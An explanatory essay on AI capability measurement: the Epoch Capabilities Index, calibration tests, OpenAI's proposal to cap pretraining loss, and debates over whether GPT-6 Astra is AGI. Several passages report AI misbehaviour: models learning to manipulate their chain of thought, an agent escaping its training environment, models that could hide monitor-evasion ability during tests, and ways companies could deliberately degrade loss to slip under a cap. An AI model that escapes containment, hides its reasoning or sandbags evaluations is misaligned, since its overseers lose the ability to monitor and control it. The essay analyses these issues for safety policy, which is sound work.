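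Giving more weight to gains near a perfect score is sensible if the last few questions are the hardest, but it also magnifies mistakes. On the 41 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, going from 39 correct answers to 40 counts for as much as going from half to two thirds, a gain of seven. A single faulty problem could make that difference. Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

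The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model with 160 therefore isn't twice as capable as one with 80. The scores also have a margin of error, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method meant to estimate it better. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), so the data aren't enough to tell which is more capable.

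In September 2026, Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167, so the order depends on what the index includes. In October, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the upward trend was continuing unabated, and the newsletter's 11 November edition reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. By then, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169, presumably because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in.

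Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models not trained to reason rose by 6. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September, and at 14 points a year the best score would have reached about 167 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored about 7 points more than that, which put it half a year ahead of the trend, although revisions to the scale may account for some of the difference.

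### Why the points may not be equal

According to Epoch AI, the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A critic can reply that this doesn't follow from the data, because Epoch's assumption of a logistic curve determines which steps count as equal.

To see why, replace each capability $C$ with $c=2^{C/5}$, which doubles every five points, and each difficulty $D$ with $d=2^{D/5}$. With $\beta=5\alpha/\ln 2$, the formula becomes

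$$\text{expected score}=\frac{c^{\beta}}{c^{\beta}+d^{\beta}}.$$

Every prediction is exactly the same as before, so no benchmark result could ever favour one scale over the other. But they give very different impressions of progress:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 150 | 174 |
| Scale that doubles every five points | 1 | 16 | 446 |
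| Expected score on ARC-AGI | 4% | 72% | 99.8% |

The three models came out a little over a year apart. On the index, progress looks almost steady, with steps of 20 and 24 points. In the second row it speeds up sharply, with the later step nearly 30 times as large as the earlier one. In the last row it slows, from a gain of 68 percentage points to one of 28.

The doubling scale in the example has an empirical basis. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. The same series of models may therefore show exponential growth in time horizon and linear growth on the index.

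Even measures with exact units don't show how much more intelligent one system is than another. A lead of 200 Elo points always gives the same expected result, but Elo measures winning, and a player who wins ten times as often needn't be ten times as intelligent. Pretraining loss measures errors in predicting text, and nobody knows how much of a gain in intelligence a given reduction corresponds to.

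The choice of scale also affects definitions of superintelligence. Todd describes a definition by the AI Futures Project under which AI is superintelligent if its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks. Suppose the median professional scores 100 on some index and the best person scores 110. Superintelligence then starts at 130. On the scale that doubles every five points, the professional scores 1, the best person scores 4 and superintelligence starts at 10, which is only about 117 on the original index. An AI that scored 120 on the original index would therefore qualify on the doubling scale but be 10 points short on the original.

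An apparent acceleration can disappear in the same way. If every ECI point above about 137 represented less than half as much intelligence as a point below it, the best models would have improved at the same pace before and after September 2024. The tests may also have contributed to the acceleration. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards consist of mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems, the kind that reasoning models are trained on. Adding them shifts what the index measures towards what the new models do best.

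Even if the acceleration is real, its cause can be unclear. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, splits the trend by company. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. He suggests that Anthropic may simply have scaled up the training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did, whereas METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's gain to AI speeding up its own development.

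### What a ranking can still do

People could tell that one day was hotter than another long before there was a reason in physics to consider all degrees equal. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water but slightly different ones in between, because the two liquids expand slightly differently. The thermometers were still useful for brewing beer despite these differences.

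Some conclusions about AI hold under any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order. For example, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, scored 137.6, while the reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Their 90% intervals don't overlap, and o1 would stay ahead on any such scale.

The delay between two models reaching similar scores is also meaningful, because it is measured in months and doesn't depend on what an ECI point is worth. China's DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April 2026 with a score of 149.2, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had in August 2025, so DeepSeek was about eight and a half months behind on this measure.

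We can also check whether a measure is useful by using it to make predictions. Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, their method assigned a higher chance of success to the one it got right about 84% of the time. Knowing only the model's average score would give 50%, the same as guessing. For questions from benchmarks that were new to the method, the figure fell to 75%.

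The lack of a unit of intelligence is a good reason to distrust statements such as "AI became twice as intelligent this year", but not to stop measuring. Safety policy depends mostly on whether a model can do some particular dangerous thing and when the next model probably will, and neither question requires a unit of intelligence. A high rank isn't enough to answer them either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index.

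### When nobody has the answer key

All these methods need somebody or something to decide which answers are right. Experts can do this below the human level, but they may not be able to above it unless checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

In mathematics, intelligence can be measured above the human range. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI, Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish, but a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People only have to check that the short statement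 at the end is the Riemann hypothesis.

A proof like this shows that a system can do something mathematicians had failed to do for over 160 years. It doesn't show how far above them the system is, since the next famous problem might be slightly harder or out of reach. Alpöge also guided the approach until, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result is therefore evidence about a mathematician working with Claude as well as about Claude.

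Outside mathematics, researchers can sometimes check an AI's answers by observing what happens. They can run a program to see whether it crashes, or test in the laboratory whether a new protein binds to its target. Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, they can also compare the AI's accuracy with that of the best human forecasters, even if nobody understands how the AI made its forecasts.

Nothing comparable exists for most of strategy and policy. If a government follows an AI's advice on pensions and the economy does well, nobody can run the same twenty years again without the advice. Human judges can compare two plans only as far as they understand them. If both plans are better than anything the judges could have thought of, the judges may choose the one that is better written.

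*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. Hong's results suggest that part of this gap is probably real, since people at Epoch know what good work at Epoch looks like. But the lack of quick, reliable scoring for open-ended tasks makes it harder to measure AI's performance on them, as well as to train it. If AI became a better strategist than any human, the usual tests might show it to be only about as good as the people marking them.

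### Knowing what one doesn't know

When there is no answer key, people have to rely partly on the AI's stated confidence in its answers. Models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is, and a more knowledgeable model can still express high confidence in wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two most capable models on the ECI, at maximum effort. The month before, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

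Suppose one model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. It gives about 88 answers, of which 18, or one in five, are wrong. Another model knows only 60 answers but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the rest. It gives about 62 answers, of which fewer than 2 are wrong. The first model would score higher on an ordinary test, but somebody who can't check the answers would be much better off with the second.

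A model that declined every question would get a rate of 0%, so we also need to know how many questions a model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis can calculate the rate only because it already has the answers. A model that admits ignorance about obscure facts may still be overconfident about a military strategy or a new economic policy, where nobody could count its wrong guesses.

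## Whether prediction error can serve as a single scale

A test of how well a model predicts text needs no experts to mark it, because the text shows what comes next. The test also penalises misplaced confidence, since the model must assign a probability to every possibility. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use this score to compare their models and to help decide when to stop making them more capable.

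### Why predicting text could take intelligence

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Grammar is enough to predict some tokens well, but others require knowledge or calculation. After "She bought 17 boxes at £23 each and paid £", a model that only imitates the look of receipts will spread its probability over many numbers, while a model that can multiply will put most of it on 391. Similarly, the next line of a computer program is easier to predict if you know what the program is for. A model predicts text better if it captures something about how the text was produced, and people produce a lot of text by thinking.

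Prediction is also equivalent to compression, as the mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948. A computer can compress a text by using short codes for tokens to which a model assigns a high probability and longer codes for the rest. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so better predictions produce a smaller file.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on very large amounts of data. If so, measuring compression would show how fast that underlying intelligence is improving. But text can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, a programmer might have called a variable "total" or "sum", and greater intelligence wouldn't help predict which.

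### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, measured before any later training. If a text has $N$ tokens, and the model gave the $i$-th token a probability of $p_i$ after seeing only the tokens before it, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^L$, which is why researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

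Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model "I really like" and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do the same for "really" and "like", then average the results. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is about 1.54. The perplexity is about 4.6, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 4.6 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

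### The losses OpenAI published

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Pachocki's essay of 22 November gave the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, summarises the abilities he linked to them:

| Loss | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
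| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences look small for such large changes in ability. A model with a loss of 0.76 could compress the code into a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 could, assuming both divide it into the same tokens.

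Loss can obscure important differences between models because it is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy. Suppose a 1,000-token proof succeeds or fails on one token, where the method is chosen. If a better model raises that token's probability from 1% to 50%, its average loss over the proof falls by $\ln(50)/1{,}000\approx0.004$. The loss would fall by about as much if the model instead raised the probability of every token, including brackets and commas, by a factor of 1.004. The first change could let the model find proofs it would otherwise miss, while the second might make no visible difference.

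It is therefore hard to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values. Pachocki describes the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as an extrapolation and doesn't know what will happen there. 杨 adds that people may not even have tests for the abilities that appear.

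No one knows how low the loss can go, either. Some error is unavoidable because no model can reliably predict choices like the programmer's variable name. If the unavoidable part of OpenAI's measure is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the error that a better model could avoid. If it is 0.3, the same step would remove only 15%. Pachocki acknowledges this, and thinks small reductions close to the minimum could bring very large gains in intelligence.

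### Limits tied to monitoring

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a new generation of tools for reading a model's reasoning. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, notes that Pachocki's essay announces neither an agreement nor a specific limit.

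*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) gives a reason for basing the limits on loss. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI tries not to train this reasoning directly, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. But this method is becoming less reliable, because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI does have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

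A model with a lower loss may not need to write out its reasoning on a problem where its predecessor did, which leaves a monitor with less to read. A limit on loss therefore restricts the part of a model's ability that is hardest to monitor. This argument supports the proposal better than the claim that loss measures intelligence in general, because it holds even if loss measures only what a model can do without visible reasoning.

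It also fits the reason Pachocki gives for hurrying. AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining methods, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that he thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. He doubts that monitoring would improve as quickly.

### A limit relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a company may pass each threshold only after it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build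 superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They recommended measuring progress by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ".

The comparison with IQ is misleading, because loss has no human reference point. Having people predict the same text doesn't provide a useful one, because people are bad at it. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicted the next token better than people do, though it could barely write a sensible page, so by this measure AI became superhuman years before ChatGPT.

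The two principles would allow the limit to loosen if people became more capable, perhaps with the help of AI. But loss wouldn't show by how much, because no model's loss would change. Pachocki himself wrote in September that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to human intelligence. He thinks AI only has to surpass people at enough things, not everything, to become very useful or very dangerous.

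Altman and Brockman partly avoid the problem by suggesting that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a comparison with people, and researchers can test it directly, for example by giving models a hidden task and counting how often human monitors notice. Loss would then mark the point at which companies must stop and run such tests. The proposal doesn't specify a value for the first threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

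OpenAI reports that in September an AI agent got out of the closed environment where the company was training it, and that the company paused work on its strongest models for a time. It paused because of this incident rather than because of a number. OpenAI wants shared rules partly because the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### Seven times faster, or catching up

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plots the losses of 13 models against their dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The calculation leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. The ratio depends on the method, and METR later gave a range of about four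 to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A change this sudden could mean that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied those two years of ordinary human progress and trained larger models on computing power that it hadn't been able to use well before. gw isn't certain of this, but treats it as the default explanation and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

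The numbers fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 in March 2023. If OpenAI reached 0.76 in autumn 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, twice the old rate but only about a quarter of the new one. Much of the sevenfold difference between the old and new rates therefore comes from how little the loss fell before 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow down once the company has used up the backlog, whereas if AI is driving the progress, the fall should continue or speed up. There is less than a year of data after the breakpoint, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

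Part of the pattern may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Loss is averaged per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. If the first has a loss of 0.91, the second has a loss of 1.01, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, the models after GPT-4 improved more than the flat stretch of the chart suggests.

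The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact. The test text is small, as OpenAI admits, and consists of code, which recent models have seen much more of in training. A model could get better at predicting code without getting better at much else. Ivanov found some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of models that anyone can download. Their losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts were strongly correlated, and his main result was the same for all three. Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models, though, so Ord may still be right about them.

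Strangely, the acceleration doesn't appear in measures of what finished models can do. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend in early 2026. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's models began improving faster on Epoch's index while their loss hardly changed.

In a research note of 5 December, reported by Techkoll, METR suggested an explanation. Models differ both in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer and in how well they predict a single token. OpenAI may have improved the first ability in 2024 and 2025 and the second in 2026. Models can think at length on the tests used in capability indices, so the indices would combine both kinds of progress into one fairly steady line. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and the explanation is only a hypothesis. Unlike most of the other explanations, though, it accounts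 for both breaks.

### Models with the same loss

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic either to publish its own losses or to explain why they were a poor measure. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did both in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, which can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve he publishes for Anthropic's models falls over time, as OpenAI's does. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. That gives gw's explanation some support, since the company that hadn't stalled shows the smaller speedup.

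The two curves can't show which company has the better model, because each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Kaplan thinks only the slopes can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Even that comparison is rough, because the same improvement in a model lowers loss more on text that leaves more room for improvement.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss ignores whatever models gain from reinforcement learning. The evidence is a set of models with almost the same loss and very different scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

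| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The best models have recently taken about a year to improve that much. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o3 scores 12 points higher. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

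The table also partly supports using loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the only two models in it without reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss has a score 10 points higher. Two models are weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if loss ranks pretrained models fairly well and fails only when later training differs.

Pachocki listed the same limitation in his essay and asked for limits based on several measurements, so he and Kaplan differ mostly in emphasis. Pachocki thinks that later training draws out intelligence a model gained in pretraining, and that the model's loss therefore shows its potential. Kaplan looks at what finished models can do, and two years of OpenAI's progress by that standard hardly show up in its models' loss.

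### How companies could get around a cap

Most measures of AI give developers an incentive to make their models look better than they are. A limit on how low a model's prediction error may go would instead give them an incentive to make their models look worse. That is much easier, because a company can deliberately spoil a model's predictions of a secret text but can't fake good ones.

Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as the test text contains one, however capable it is otherwise. A company could raise its model's loss more subtly by making the model reserve 10% of its probability for a meaningless token that never occurs. Every real token then gets 90% of the probability it would have had, which adds $-\ln(0.9)\approx0.105$ to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would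 appear to have a loss of about 0.87, close to GPT-4.5's. The company could later delete the meaningless token and recover the original model.

An auditor who could examine the model would catch that trick, but other tricks look like ordinary engineering. oaoage reports Kaplan's concern that a company could change its number by how it arranges training or formats the test. For instance, it could move most of the code from pretraining to a later stage. The pretrained model would then predict code badly, even though the finished model would write it well. A company might have good reasons for doing this, so a rule against it would be hard to write.

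Companies could also obey the cap and put their effort into reinforcement learning instead. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised a similar problem with laws that assume more capable AI will come from more pretraining, since companies were already turning to reasoning methods. Kaplan thinks the shift could make AI more dangerous, and Pachocki's September essay describes how that might happen. If a model with generally good intentions gets enough training on very hard objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning and bend its principles as far as the goal requires.

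On the other hand, much of what models gain from reinforcement learning passes through a chain of thought that people can read. Whether a cap would make AI safer therefore depends on whether the benefit of keeping more of the reasoning visible outweighs the harm of training models harder to achieve goals. Nobody has measured either. The benefit may not last, since Pachocki himself reports that models are learning to manipulate their reasoning.

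### How much progress a cap would stop

Ivanov tried to estimate how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, which range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one on texts written after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for the different tokenizers. Then he fitted a formula of the form

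$$\text{ECI}=a-b\,L+c\,t,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $t$ is the release date. The coefficient $c$ shows how many points a model gains per year if its loss doesn't change. It came out at 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (35% to 75%).

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't take this as an argument against a cap, since it would still slow progress, and half speed may even be the right pace.

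The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, but the data cover only 19 models. Ivanov left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it didn't fit on the machine he was using. Restricting the analysis to a single laboratory's models changed the estimate more than the other checks did, although 52% stayed within the error bars.

Ivanov's annual rate is more likely to be too low than too high as a forecast of progress under a cap on loss. The developers of these 19 models faced no cap, so they divided their effort between pretraining and everything else. A cap would give them a strong reason to move researchers and computing to the work it didn't limit. The sample also includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the largest known gain at a fixed loss, which came from the introduction of reasoning itself. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in eleven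 months with almost no change in loss, more than three times the annual rate Ivanov found. A discovery of the same size after companies had agreed on a cap would quickly make the cap much weaker.

A bias in the other direction is possible, because developers of open-weight models can train them on answers written by more capable closed models. This raises the open models' scores without much effect on the pretrained model's loss. The leading companies have no stronger models to copy, so they might improve more slowly under a cap.

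### What a loss threshold could define

Suppose a treaty defined superintelligence as any AI whose loss on some agreed text was below 0.70. The definition would be precise, the scale wouldn't saturate at the human level, and a company would know the result as soon as pretraining ended, before training the model to do anything useful or dangerous. Few other measures give a result this early. Most of the thresholds for AI research, for instance, require a finished model or months of observing its effects.

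But the definition would soon stop matching what people mean by "superintelligence". By Ivanov's estimate, a model that stayed just above the loss threshold would be about 7 points more capable a year later, roughly the difference between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, and still wouldn't count as superintelligent. After a few years, the treaty might allow a model far more capable than the one it was written to prevent. The treaty could compensate by raising the minimum loss every year, but choosing the size of each increase would require some other measure of capability.

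Loss works better for defining something narrower, such as "a pretrained model stronger than any that this company has monitored successfully". This definition compares a company's new model with its earlier ones on the same text, so it needs neither a human baseline nor a common scale. If the new model goes beyond this limit, the company has to show that its monitors still work before starting reinforcement learning. This is close to what Pachocki proposes, and a second limit on what the finished model can do would meet most of Kaplan's objections.

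Kaplan's alternative is to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to what worries both companies, but a model that has it may also be good at hiding that ability during a test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures that don't come from testing models, including how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

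The reliability of any of these numbers depends on who measures it. OpenAI's test consists of secret code, and Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so for now the public has to trust the curves each company reports. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. Evaluators with that much access at every company could test all the models on the same unpublished text, measure loss per character instead of per token, and check how each model was trained.

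## Whether the definitions agree on one system, and whether to keep the word AGI

Outside evaluators could establish exactly what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. GPT-6 Astra is a good example because researchers have tested it extensively and two prominent people in the industry linked it to the arrival of AGI within days of its release.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

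OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

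Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived*. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but making it twice on such different grounds suggests that he had no fixed threshold in mind.

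Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted a week after the launch. The Next Web interprets Brockman as using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

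### Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. For both Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain through its design. This may be too easy for neural networks, since nobody can trace most of what they write back to design decisions.

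The best direct evidence for Astra comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games and FrontierMath. It scores lower on tests closer to ordinary work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark for AGI.

Some of the proposed tests require a body. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Astra can't do that alone, and its scores on screen-based tests don't show whether it could with a good robot. The society also lists the Robot Student Test, which requires earning a university degree like any other student, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures how many human jobs machines can do. The society notes that Astra has never been directly tested on many proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

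Marcus preferred ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. They considered success at eight or more strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks, such as writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality, look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Hardly anyone could pass eight of the ten, so an AI as capable as most people would fail.

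The society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The result shows what OpenAI's systems can do together, so it matters for a definition that refers to "systems" but not for a claim about Astra.

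Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies the main definitions of AGI and superintelligence to Astra. Where Astra has no result, the table uses the result of the closest model that has one.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main evidence |
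|---|---|---|
| AI that isn't narrow | Yes | It does many kinds of task, as language models have for years |
| Turing's game | Probably | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 |
| As good as people at nearly all mental tasks (Hinton) | Probably not | Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch's standard for employees |
| Levels of AGI (DeepMind) | Unknown | The 2025 update rated the best systems "Emerging" |
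| Ten abilities of an educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unknown | GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Cannot be applied | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no threshold |
| Any skill a person can acquire, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Shown only for the test games | 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | The best agent in July completed about 16% of freelance projects |
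| Critical level for AI research (OpenAI) | No | OpenAI describes its system as a research intern |
| Self-improvement scale (Chojecki) | Unknown | Nobody has applied it to a real system |
| Efficient relative to humanity (Yudkowsky) | No | People can still improve on GPT-6.2 Astra's work |
| Better than tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything (DeepMind) | No | Its successor fell short of ordinary professional work |
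| Decisive strategic advantage | Almost certainly not | Anthropic has models of similar ability |
| Self-sufficient AI | No | AI still depends on people for power, chips and repairs |

Astra meets the two oldest and least demanding definitions but none of the definitions of superintelligence. When people argue about AGI, they usually have in mind the definitions in between. For those, the evidence is either incomplete or suggests that Astra probably doesn't meet them.

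In early 2026 Todd concluded that AI met none of four prominent definitions: Hinton's, OpenAI's, DeepMind's and that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that the best models couldn't match children at Pokémon and often failed at simple web navigation, but Astra is much better at both games and computer use. His main reason, that AI was poor at long, loosely defined projects, still seems to hold. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without checking and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened before Astra's release, so a newer model might do better.

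Several verdicts would also change depending on how reliable the system must be. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 can work independently for about 12 hours if it only needs to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time. Most definitions in the table describe what an AI "can" do without specifying how often it must succeed.

### Disagreements about facts and about meaning

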